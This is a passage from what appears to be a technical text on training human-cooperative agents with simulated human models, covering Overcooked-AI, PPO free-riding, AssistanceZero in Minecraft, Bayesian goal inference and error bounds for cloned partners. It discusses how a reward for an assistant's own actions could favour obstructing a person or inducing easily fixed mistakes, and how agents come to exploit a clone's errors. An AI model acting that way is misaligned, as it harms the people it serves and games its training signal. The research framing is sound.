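Here $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and the clip function limits it to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Carroll and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05. Once a good action has become 5 percent more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective until the next round. The policy therefore changes slowly, which matters because the advantages come from games that the old policy played.

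An agent that starts out moving at random will hardly ever deliver a soup, so it learns little from a reward for deliveries alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore added small rewards for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking and lifting the soup out. They reduced these to zero over the first 1 million steps in Cramped Room and the first 6 million in Asymmetric Advantages, after which only deliveries earned a reward.

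### When the agent leaves the cooking to the clone

Training the agent with a competent clone from the start often produced a bad teammate. Carroll and colleagues found that in most layouts, the agent never learned to play well and let the clone earn the reward alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the clone scores 80 points when nobody disturbs it. An untrained agent wanders into its path and cuts the score to 60. If the agent learns to stand in a corner, the score returns to 80. A skilled agent could raise it to 160, but a half-skilled one that carries onions and blocks the pot might cut it to 70. PPO moves in small steps toward higher return, so it climbs from 60 to 80 and stays there. It has reached a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the score even though a large one could raise it much higher. A more competent clone makes the problem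 worse, because the team then scores more while the agent does nothing.

In Overcooked-AI, an idle agent earns less than it could, but that isn't true of every cooperative task. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player receives the shared reward minus a private penalty for its own effort. In these games, leaving the work to a partner can be the best response, and a standard form of PPO consistently learned to do so. Qu, Zhang and colleagues change the objective so that each agent prepares for a partner who may do less than expected. A free-rider loses a great deal if its partner stops working, so under this objective it has to contribute something itself. Overcooked-AI as Carroll and colleagues built it has no such penalty for effort, and there the agent mainly needs a better starting point.

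### Starting in self-play

Carroll and colleagues began training with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself. Both start untrained, so neither can rely on the other's deliveries for reward, and they earn nothing from deliveries until they learn to cook. Once they can, the program replaces the copy with the clone in a growing share of the games.

In Cramped Room, the agent plays only with itself for the first 500,000 steps. From then until step 3 million, the share of self-play falls in a straight line:

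$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{3{,}000{,}000 - t}{2{,}500{,}000}.$$

Halfway through the change from self-play to the clone, at 1.75 million steps, the agent plays half its games with the clone. After 3 million steps it plays only with the clone. The small rewards for onions and dishes end at 1 million steps, when 80 percent of games are still self-play, so the agent already has to earn its reward by delivering soup before the clone becomes its usual partner.

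Training the agents in self-play before pairing them with the clone improved them, but it also gave them habits that they then had to unlearn with the clone.

Forced Coordination was the only layout where Carroll and colleagues used no self-play. A wall separates the two cooks. One has the onions and dishes but cannot reach a pot, and the other can cook and deliver but has to wait for supplies. The clone cannot serve a soup alone, so an idle agent earns no reward. Self-play also has a drawback in this kind of kitchen. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that an agent that depends on its partner for ingredients and tools can learn only after the partner has passed some over, which rarely happens in random play. A clone that sometimes passes an onion might therefore be a better first partner than an untrained copy of the agent.

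The schedule did not fully solve the problem in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks have separate rooms and so different jobs. In one of the two starting positions, training went poorly and the agent still left most of the hard work to its partner. With the positions swapped, the agent and the held-out clone scored more than a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the role the agent had played poorly, which the clone took after the swap, is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

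### The 2019 simulation

To find out whether training with a clone had helped, Carroll and colleagues paired several kinds of agent with the held-out clone. Each pair played 400-step games, 100 for each of five random seeds. The agents were:

- *Self-play* agents, trained by PPO.
- Agents from *population-based training*, in which three agents learn by playing with one another. At intervals, a copy of the best agent replaces the worst, with small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.
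- The *imitation* agent, which is simply the training clone put in the agent's place.
- The *clone-trained* agent, which follows the schedule above in every layout except Forced Coordination.
- A *reference* agent, trained in the same way but with the held-out clone itself, so that it meets the same partner in training and in the test.

The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well with partners of their own kind. Their scores fell so far with the held-out clone that they struggled to match a plain imitation agent. The clone-trained agent outscored both and came closer to the reference agent's score.

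Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the held-out clone plays worse than a trained agent. Even the reference agent, which had trained for this partner, scored less with it than two self-play agents scored together. But the reference agent scored far more with the clone than a self-play agent did. Since both had the same partner, that difference must come from the self-play agent cooperating badly.

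One of the paper's reviewers doubted that imitation was a fair comparison, since an agent that works alongside a person has no reason to act like one. The comparison is useful because it tests whether acting like a person is enough to make a good teammate. The imitation agent fell well short of the reference agent, so most of the available gain came from responding to the partner.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the clone-trained agent and the reference agent to differences between the two clones. An inaccurate human model probably hurts performance more than that gap suggests. The clones use the same features and network design and imitate players recruited in the same way, so they resemble each other more than either resembles a new person. Liang and colleagues do not score clone-trained agents with a held-out clone, because such agents can easily exploit the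 test.

Strouse and colleagues found the same ranking using newly recorded games, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a billion training steps. Their clone-trained agents scored significantly more than self-play agents when paired with a held-out clone, although Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains agents with many artificial partners and no human data, did better still.

The reason training with the clone helps is less certain. A clone draws its actions at random and makes mistakes, so it leads the agent into many situations that two self-play agents would never reach. Any erratic partner might therefore help, even one that doesn't act like a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-based training, which should also expose an agent to more situations, failed in the same way as self-play. This is weak evidence, because three agents with identical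 networks that learn together may well end up playing alike.

They also conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and they proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to test this. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Jha and colleagues have since trained agents this way, using only self-play, and the agents cooperate effectively with people. So the 2019 simulation is good evidence that a clone is a better training partner than a copy of the agent when the agent trains in a single kitchen, but it doesn't establish that the agent needs human data.

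### Planners that got stuck

Carroll and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with planning programs, which compute their moves instead of learning them. Planning required so much computation that it was feasible in only two layouts. Even there, they simulated just 100 steps and multiplied the scores by four.

The first planner assumes an optimal partner. It computes the best plan for both cooks over the next three deliveries, takes only the first action, then observes what the partner did and replans. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply when paired with the held-out clone. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, since the planner assumed a partner who never wastes a step.

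A learned agent may fail with an erratic partner because it ends up in situations it has never practiced. A planner can compute a plan from any situation, so unfamiliarity doesn't hurt it, and its losses came from wrong predictions about its partner.

The other planner uses a clone to predict what its partner will do next, and searches for the best plan given those predictions. If the partner acts randomly, there are too many possible futures to search, so Carroll and colleagues made every clone deterministic by having it always take its most probable action. The planner performed well with the held-out clone when it used that same clone to make its predictions. When it used the training clone instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

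A small error can cause this. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to leave the pot, because the training clone would leave in that situation, but the held-out clone's most probable action is to stay. Nothing in the kitchen changes, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again, and the clone stays again. Because both players and the game are deterministic, any situation that occurs twice will recur until time runs out. The rule that frees a clone after three steps in one place would not end a loop in which the players walk back and forth.

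Randomness would have ended most of these loops quickly. If the partner had left the pot with a probability of only 0.2 at each step, the chance of it still being there after 20 steps would have been about 1 percent. PPO agents trained and played with clones that sampled their actions, so the same inaccuracy in the model only lowered their scores somewhat, while it ruined the planner's whole game. The comparison is therefore unfair to planning in general, because the planner failed from a combination of a wrong model and a simplification that left it no way to recover.

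### Using both pots, leading and giving way

Carroll and colleagues also watched the agents play with clones and with people. They describe their observations as speculative, and they did not count how often each behavior occurred.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the upper of the two pots, while people use both. A self-play agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the upper pot while the partner was filling the lower one. The clone-trained agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

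In Coordination Ring, the two cooks share a circular path and block each other if they go opposite ways. For each part of the job, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if everyone would go in one particular direction. People have no such preference, so the agents collided with their human partners and kept pushing until the humans gave way. The clone-trained agent could both lead and follow. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the direction its partner had chosen. When it carried a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way.

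One would expect a best response to this clone to give way. The clone blends the behavior of players who went around in different directions, so an agent that always went clockwise would have kept running into it. The agent can avoid many of those collisions by using its partner's position and orientation, which are part of its input.

The agent's insistence on the shorter route is more worrying, because it may have learned to lead from a rule that Carroll and colleagues added to repair their clone. Under this rule, the clone makes a random move after standing in the same place for three steps, so an agent that holds its ground in a narrow passage will soon get through.

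### Two layouts with poor clones

The clones for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit played much worse than people, and the clone-trained agent later did less well with real players in those layouts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the poor clones caused this by giving the agent wrong expectations of its partner.

In the Counter Circuit layout, carrying onions around the kitchen earns a moderate score with any partner, while passing them over the counter is faster only if the partner picks them up. If the clone seldom picks them up, an agent trained with it scores higher by carrying. The agent could then keep carrying onions when it plays with a person who would have put passed onions straight in the pot.

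Clones stand in one place most of the time, and *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* suggests that the speed of the recorded games is the reason. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues refitted clones to the 2019 games, they gave rare actions more weight and left out every step in which both players stood still. Both changes improved the clones.

Their experiments also indicate that the clone is only part of the explanation. They used the same clones to train an ordinary clone-trained agent and a two-level agent, in which a "manager" chooses the next subtask, such as fetching a dish, and a "worker" carries it out. The table gives each agent's average points per 400-step game across three partners: a held-out clone, a self-play agent and an agent that acts at random.

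| Layout | Ordinary agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 200 | 278 |
| Cramped Room | 143 | 178 |
| Coordination Ring | 79 | 133 |
| Forced Coordination | 73 | 78 |
| Counter Circuit | 17 | 91 |

In Counter Circuit, the ordinary agent averaged less than one soup per game, while the two-level agent averaged more than four. Both trained with the same clone, so a poor clone cannot fully explain the ordinary agent's lower score. The two-level agent probably did better partly because its worker practices each subtask separately and earns reward only for completing it, so it cannot benefit from the clone's work. The worker also receives a bonus for using counters that save steps, which is particularly helpful in Counter Circuit.

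In Forced Coordination, the same change added only about five points. Neither cook can do the other's job in this layout, so a better agent gains little when its partner does not pass the onions or cook them.

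## Training a Minecraft assistant that cannot see the goal

The Overcooked-AI agents knew which soup to cook, but the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained has to infer which house its partner is building. It must do so from the blocks the partner places and breaks, early enough for its help to matter. Training with a fixed human model makes this possible, but it also makes the assistant depend on that model to learn what a partner's actions reveal about the goal.

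### The human model as partner and as evidence

As in Overcooked-AI, fixing the human policy, here $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, turns the two-player game into a single-agent problem. The difference is that the human's moves now also depend on the goal house $\theta$:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\,T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

The assistant sees $s$ but not $\theta$. A decision problem with a hidden part like this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The goal stays the same for the whole session, so in principle the assistant could keep a probability $b(\theta)$ for every house and update it by Bayes' rule after each human action:

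$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The starting probabilities come from the set of houses used in training. The assistant's own actions don't appear in the update because it chose them without seeing the goal.

Both formulas use the human model, the first as the partner and the second as the measure of evidence. An error in the human model can therefore make this assistant build the wrong house, whereas in Overcooked-AI it would only give the agent wrong expectations about its partner.

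Suppose there are only two possible houses, A and B, and they are equally likely. The human model places a certain corner block with a probability of 0.6 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B. When the assistant sees its partner place that block, the probability of A becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

A second, independent placement with the same two probabilities triples the odds again, from 3:1 to 9:1, so the probability of A is now 0.9. If a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a block that belongs only to house A has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the assistant starts building A.

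Now suppose that real people place the corner block equally often whichever house they want. The two placements then leave the probability of A at 0.5. The assistant still builds A with 90 percent confidence every time it sees them, and it is wrong half the time. Its blocks average 0 points each instead of 0.8. Watching more placements of the same kind doesn't help. After five, the assistant is over 99 percent confident and still wrong half the time.

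Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters for inferring the goal. A model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would give the same 0.75 after one placement, even though it greatly overstates how often people place the block. That model would be a misleading training partner, but the inference would still be correct. Another model may predict people's actions well on average but get the differences between goals wrong. The cross-entropy loss that developers use to compare human models does not separate these two kinds of error.

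Some actions carry no information about the human's goal. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking game, the human's first block doesn't reveal which shape the human wants, because both shapes need one. A correct human model gives that action the same probability under both goals, so the robot's belief doesn't change. If the model instead treats the action as evidence, the robot updates its belief when it shouldn't.

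Assuming the two placements are independent can also be misleading. People build in runs, so ten blocks along one edge may reflect a single decision about where to start. Under a human model without memory, they would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues' clone has a memory and receives the previous action as input, which should reduce this problem.

The assistant also has to decide when it knows enough to act. *MindZero* (2026) studies this choice in a grid-world task where a helper watches someone assemble two colored blocks. A helper that infers the goal late can contribute little, but committing early to the wrong goal may incur a large penalty when the helper has to switch.

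### A reward for each correct block

The reward in the Minecraft game is the fall in *edit distance*, $d(s,\theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions still needed to finish the house:

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues write the two terms in the opposite order, but that order would penalize correct blocks, which they say earn 1 point.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the edit distance at the start of the session minus the edit distance at the end, regardless of who placed which block. An assistant can therefore raise the return only by getting more of the house finished or, since later rewards count for less, by getting it finished sooner. The reward does not penalize human effort. If the human takes fewer actions, it is because the assistant has already done some of the work.

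### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm behind the Overcooked-AI agents, to train an assistant with a clone as its partner. They gave the assistant recurrent layers so that it could remember the session, then tested the pair on 1,000 episodes with houses the assistant had not seen in training. The clone alone finished 70.8 percent of the house with 200 place and break actions. With the PPO assistant, which contributed nothing, it finished 71.6 percent with 203 actions.

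If a block has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant chooses among more than 20,000 actions, and a random block is usually wrong. Building therefore loses points on average, while standing still loses none, so the assistant soon learns to stop building. To earn a positive reward on average, it would have to predict at least some parts of the house correctly more than half the time. But with PPO, it learns to predict the house only through the rewards for building, and by then it hardly builds.

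The shared reward makes the problem harder because much of the reward that follows an assistant's action comes from blocks the clone places, which the assistant controls only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes lose a point. In sessions of up to 1,500 steps, it is hard to work out with PPO which of the assistant's actions helped. Some PPO assistants only walked about or stood still, while others repeatedly placed and broke the same block. Repeating this loses almost no reward, since the assistant regains the point it lost for a wrong block when it breaks that block.

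Laidlaw and colleagues tried several fixes, adding each to the ones before, and the table shows the results at each step. The last column is the share of the house that the assistant built.

| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clone alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| + recurrent layers removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
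| + block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The block-placing loss applies when the assistant puts a block in a cell that belongs to the house. It pushes the assistant toward the material the goal has in that cell, so the assistant learns even when it places the wrong kind of block there. The researchers reduced this loss to zero over the first 2 million steps.

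They also tested 21 combinations of these repairs and other training settings. Most assistants still built almost nothing, and with one of them the clone finished only 62.4 percent of the house, less than it finished alone.

In one unsuccessful attempt to fix PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues gave the network an extra output that predicted the goal house and trained it on the correct answer, as they later did in AssistanceZero. Even with the best combination of fixes that included this output, the assistant built only 2.8 percent of the house. Information about the goal during training was therefore not enough, because the network also had to learn to turn its predictions into useful actions.

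### Paying the assistant only for its own blocks

Rewarding the assistant for its own actions removes the noise from the clone's blocks, but it changes the task. The full reward has one part for each player:

$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) = R^H(s,a^H;\theta) + R^R(s,a^R;\theta).$$

The repaired version keeps only $R^R$. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it may reward an assistant for stopping the human from acting so that the assistant can take those actions itself.

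Suppose a person is about to place five correct blocks along a wall, but the assistant stands in the way. By the end of the session, the assistant has placed three of the blocks and the person has placed none. The shared reward is 2 points lower than if the assistant had left the person alone, but the assistant's own-action reward is 3 points higher.

The own-action reward also lets the assistant gain from the person's mistakes. If the person places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared reward totals zero because the correction cancels the error. The own-action reward ignores the error and gives the assistant 1 point for the correction, so training could favor behavior that leads people into easily fixed mistakes.

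The simulated results show no sign of obstruction. The clone took 200 actions both before and after the change, and the pair finished slightly more of the house. But the assistant built just 3.5 percent of the house, so these results are a poor test of whether it would obstruct its partner. The incentive matters more for a capable assistant, which could find better ways to take over the work. AssistanceZero trains on the shared reward.

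Even the shared reward doesn't depend on who does the building. That suits someone who just wants the house finished, but not someone who wants to become a better builder. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a coach for people learning to fly racing drones. The coach blends an expert's controls with the learner's and is rewarded when the learner's skill improves, which sometimes requires letting the learner crash. In a study with 33 people, average lap times fell by 27.9 percent with this coach and by 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two other coaching methods.

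Wang and colleagues also turn the two-player problem into a POMDP by putting a simulated learner into the environment, and they solve it with PPO. PPO can therefore work when something about the person is hidden, even though it failed in Minecraft. Their coach has to estimate a single number, the learner's skill, and receives the true value during training. The Minecraft assistant has to infer which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses is the goal, and it never receives the answer as an input.

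### AssistanceZero: four predictions from one network

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn prediction and action together from one noisy signal. Their alternative, AssistanceZero, learns to predict through supervised learning and then uses those predictions to plan. It extends AlphaZero, whose tree search requires the reward and the next situation for every action it considers. The assistant has neither, because the reward depends on a house it cannot see and the next situation depends on a move the human hasn't made yet.

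A single recurrent network reads the history $h$ of the session, meaning everything both players have done and the grids that resulted. It has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The *policy head*, $\pi^{\phi}(a^R \mid h)$, gives a probability for each assistant action.
- The *value head*, $\hat V^{\phi}(h)$, estimates the return from this point on.
- The *goal head*, $\hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h)$, predicts what the finished house looks like.
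- The *human-action head*, $\hat p^{\phi}(a^H \mid h)$, predicts the human's next action.

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. For each of the 1,100 cells in the grid, the goal head gives a probability for each of the ten block types. This takes 11,000 numbers, whereas giving a probability for every possible house would take $10^{400}$. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of goals, such as the one Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose for assistance games, would be infeasible at this scale.

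Predicting each cell separately loses some information. If a house has either a flat roof or a pitched one, the head can give each of the relevant cells a probability of one half, but it cannot represent which cells belong to the same roof. This doesn't matter for choosing the next block, because the edit distance is a sum over cells, so the expected reward depends only on the cell in question. For longer plans, the search works around the problem by running the network again after every simulated move.

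The simulator stores the goal house, so training can compare the goal head's predictions with it. The loss is lowest when the head gives each cell the probability that Bayes' rule would give if people acted like the human model, although the network never applies the rule explicitly. In the two-house example, an assistant trained with that human model would learn to output 0.75 after one corner block and 0.9 after two. Longer training would bring its predictions closer to those numbers, whether or not they are right for real people.

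### Planning with an uncertain goal

During training, AssistanceZero runs 100 short simulations before each of the assistant's actions. One simulation goes as follows:

1. At the current history, the search picks an assistant action by the same rule as piKL, with the policy head's probabilities in place of the clone's.
2. It draws a human action at random from the human-action head's probabilities.
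3. It applies both actions to the grid, adds them to the history to form $h'$, and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is new to the search. There the value head estimates the rest of the return, and the search updates the average return of each action along the path.

After the simulations, the assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often. Because there are so many possible actions, the search first chooses a type, such as "place a block", and then the cell and the material.

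The reward estimate in step 3 is an average over the goals the network considers possible:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h')\,R^H(s,a^H;\theta) + \sum_{\theta} \hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h)\,R^R(s,a^R;\theta).$$

The human's part of the expected reward uses the goal prediction made after the simulated actions, and the assistant's part uses the one made before them. A person who puts stone in a cell probably wants stone there, so the action is evidence that stone is correct, but the assistant's own placement is not evidence about the goal. If the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.7 in a cell, the assistant's expected reward for placing stone there is 0.4. Using the later prediction for both parts would give the same result on average but add noise from the randomly drawn human action.

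Since each simulated human action changes the goal prediction, the search can also show when the assistant should wait before placing a block. Suppose a cell is equally likely to hold wood or stone. Placing either one now has an expected reward of zero. If the human's next action will make one material 90 percent likely, then waiting one step and placing that material has an expected reward of 0.8, or 0.76 after discounting. In the meantime, the assistant can do work that doesn't depend on the material, such as digging the foundation.

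How well this kind of waiting works depends on how accurately the human-action head, which learned from the human model, predicts what people will do. If real people do not make the revealing move predicted in the search, the assistant waits without gaining the information.

### The five-term loss

AssistanceZero alternates between playing and learning. It plays 256 sessions in parallel for 64 steps each, stores the results, and adjusts the network on a sample of recent play. Over a stretch of $n$ steps, the loss averages a weighted sum of five terms, with weights $w_1$ to $w_5$:

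$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(w_1 P_t + w_2 V_t + w_3 B_t + w_4 H_t + w_5 C_t\right).$$

- $P_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi^{\phi}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)$ trains the policy head to imitate the search, whose choices are $\pi_t^{\text{search}}$.
- $V_t = \big(G_t - \hat V^{\phi}(h_t)\big)^2$ compares the value head's estimate with $G_t$, the discounted return that followed.
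- $B_t = -\log \hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h_t)$ trains the goal head to predict the true goal.
- $H_t = -\log \hat p^{\phi}(a_t^H \mid h_t)$ trains the human-action head to predict what the human model did next.
- $C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^{\phi}(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big)$ measures how far the goal head has moved from an earlier prediction, $\hat p_t(\theta)$.

The last term, $C_t$, keeps the goal head's predictions from shifting too quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that this head tended to overfit to the most recent houses. A full session uses the same 256 houses for about 23 rounds of play, so the network can start to predict those houses everywhere. The term penalizes departures from $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction the network made when it originally played that step. Its weight grows from 0 to 30 over training.

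Without this term, the assistant built 18.1 percent of the house instead of 25.2 percent. Both figures have a margin of about 5 points, so the benefit is likely but not certain. Memory made a much clearer difference. Without recurrent layers, the assistant's net contribution was −0.6 percent.

PPO did slightly better without recurrent layers, possibly because the assistant rarely got as far as acting on a guess about the house. Remembering the evidence would then have brought it no reward, while the extra layers would have made training harder.

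### Results with simulated builders

The AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house when paired with the clone. The clone's place and break actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 70.8 to 79.8 percent. The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off search during testing and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

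AssistanceZero used more computation in training than PPO. It ran for 8.2 million steps with a search at each one, while the final PPO assistant ran for about 4.9 million steps without search. More training might have helped PPO a little, but probably not enough to match AssistanceZero, because the PPO assistant had already converged to building almost nothing.

For the final assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the clone with the piKL model, which builds at about human speed. They compared this assistant with two that learned by imitation, in ways modeled on how developers train language models:

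- The *pretrained* assistant learned from 10,000 sessions in which the clone built alone. Laidlaw and colleagues removed the goal from these recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. In play, the network mostly sticks to actions it considers likely, much as a code-completion tool fills in a line when the ending seems obvious.
- The *fine-tuned* assistant started from the pretrained one and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. The researchers searched through 540 combinations of training settings to find the best version.

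All three assistants played with the piKL model.

| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (piKL model alone) | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated builder 66 actions, or 27 percent, and the other two saved about 5. The small rise in the share of the house completed is within the margin of error. With the clone, the saving in actions was only 21 percent, even though the assistant built a similar share. The clone is slow and leaves much of the house unfinished, so some of the help went into completing more of it. The piKL model nearly finishes the house without help, so more of the assistant's work reduces the number of actions the builder takes.

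The pretrained assistant probably did poorly because it predicts what the builder will do rather than what would help the builder. The most predictable action is often another step in some direction, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement. Fine-tuning on a real helper should in principle fix this, but nine sessions contain few examples of the right help at the right moment. Small errors also compound for a cloned helper, as they do for a cloned builder.

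With only 18 recorded sessions, a developer gets a far better assistant by building a human model and running reinforcement learning against it than by imitating the helper directly. The comparison is less informative about imitation with plenty of data, which is the usual situation for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows imitation in language model training, because raters would have had to judge single actions, such as one step to the left, out of context.

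All of these figures also come from tests in which AssistanceZero played with the same human model it had trained with. The houses were new, but the partner's habits and the meaning of its actions stayed the same. These tests show that AssistanceZero can solve the game with a given human model, which PPO could not do, but they don't establish whether the model's actions mean what a real person's actions mean. Laidlaw and colleagues later tested the assistant with 16 people.

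### Retraining on the user, and doing without a human model

One way to correct a human model is to keep learning from the person who uses the assistant. Gensyn, a company that builds a network for distributed machine learning, tried this with an open-source Minecraft assistant based on AssistanceZero. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that starts with little knowledge beyond the game's commands. After each session, the program trains an updated assistant on the recording of the player's actions. In principle, this could replace the model's mistaken habits with the player's real ones. However, a single session is tiny compared with 8.2 million simulated steps, and the announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant improved. Gensyn no longer maintains the project, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

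The Minecraft game also assumes that the person has one complete goal from the start. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption for conversational assistants and let the set of possible goals change as the person talks.

A more radical alternative is to have no fixed human model and let both players learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple repeated game. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts once, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the same reward. Over many rounds, the two players try to do as well as the best fixed pair of policies.

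The number of such pairs grows quickly. With five possible preferences and four actions for each player, there are $4^5 \times 4^4 = 262{,}144$ pairs. A fixed human policy would make this small game easy, because the assistant could find its best reply to each of the four human actions separately.

When neither policy is fixed, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. This is a worst-case limit, so learners may do much better in a particular game.

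The guarantee also requires the assistant to learn the true reward after every round and the human to follow the learning algorithm given in the paper. These conditions would rarely hold for an assistant working with real people. The assistant can do without a model of human behavior only because the theory assumes that the human follows this algorithm.

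## How agents come to exploit the clone's errors

AssistanceZero reduced its simulated builder's work by 27 percent, but people will get the same benefit only if they respond to the assistant roughly as the human model did. Reinforcement learning makes this less likely because it tends to lead an agent into situations where the model's errors increase the agent's reward.

### How far a simulated score can be off

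Consider a fixed agent that plays for $T$ steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In a situation $s$, measure the clone's error by the total variation distance between its action probabilities and a person's:

$$\varepsilon(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_b \left|\pi_{\text{clone}}(b \mid s) - \pi_{\text{person}}(b \mid s)\right|.$$

The error is 0 if the two always choose with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action.

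We can compare an episode with the person to one with the clone, starting both in the same state and using the same random draws for the agent and the game. The partners' random choices can be paired so that they pick the same action in state $s$ with probability $1-\varepsilon(s)$. The two episodes are identical until the partners first pick different actions. If that happens at step $t$, only $T-t+1$ steps of reward remain, so the returns can differ by at most $T-t+1$.

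Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the average of $\varepsilon(s)$ over the situations that this agent and the person reach at step $t$. The probability that the first difference comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, so

$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{clone}},\pi_R)-J(\pi_{\text{person}},\pi_R)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t \le T^2\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the episode. One factor of $T$ counts the chances for a first difference, and the other counts the reward at stake after it.

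*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a version for discounted rewards, which applies here if the fixed agent is treated as part of the person's environment. The gap then grows with the square of the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 steps at the discount factor used in Minecraft. The paper also constructs a small example where the gap does grow that fast. It proves that the gap grows only in proportion to the horizon for a more elaborate method, generative adversarial imitation. However, that method would have to match recordings of people playing with this particular agent, which can't be collected until the agent exists.

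The bound is often too loose to be useful. In a 400-step game, an average error of 1 percent gives a limit of 1,600, although no return can exceed 400. If the error is 1 percent in every situation, the probability that the episodes have separated by step $t$ is at most $1-0.99^t$, and summing this over all 400 steps lowers the limit to about 303. Even that is a worst case, since players in a kitchen usually lose only a moment to a wrong step and then recover. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) finds the same looseness in a standard bound for learned environments and replaces it with the tightest possible one.

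The more serious problem is that the bound uses the error in situations that the agent and the person reach together, while cloning limits the error only in situations from the recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the same mismatch in learned models of physical systems. They take the largest ratio, $c$, between how often the new policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. The average error in the agent's games can then be up to $c$ times the average error in the recordings.

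Suppose a situation makes up 1 in 1,000 recorded steps but 1 in 5 steps of the agent's games, so $c$ is at least 200. If the clone is always wrong in that situation, its average error rises by 0.001 on the recordings, which would be hard to detect in a test on held-out games, and by 0.2 in games with the agent. If the situation never occurs in the recordings, the recordings place no limit on the error.

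### Why training favors flattering errors

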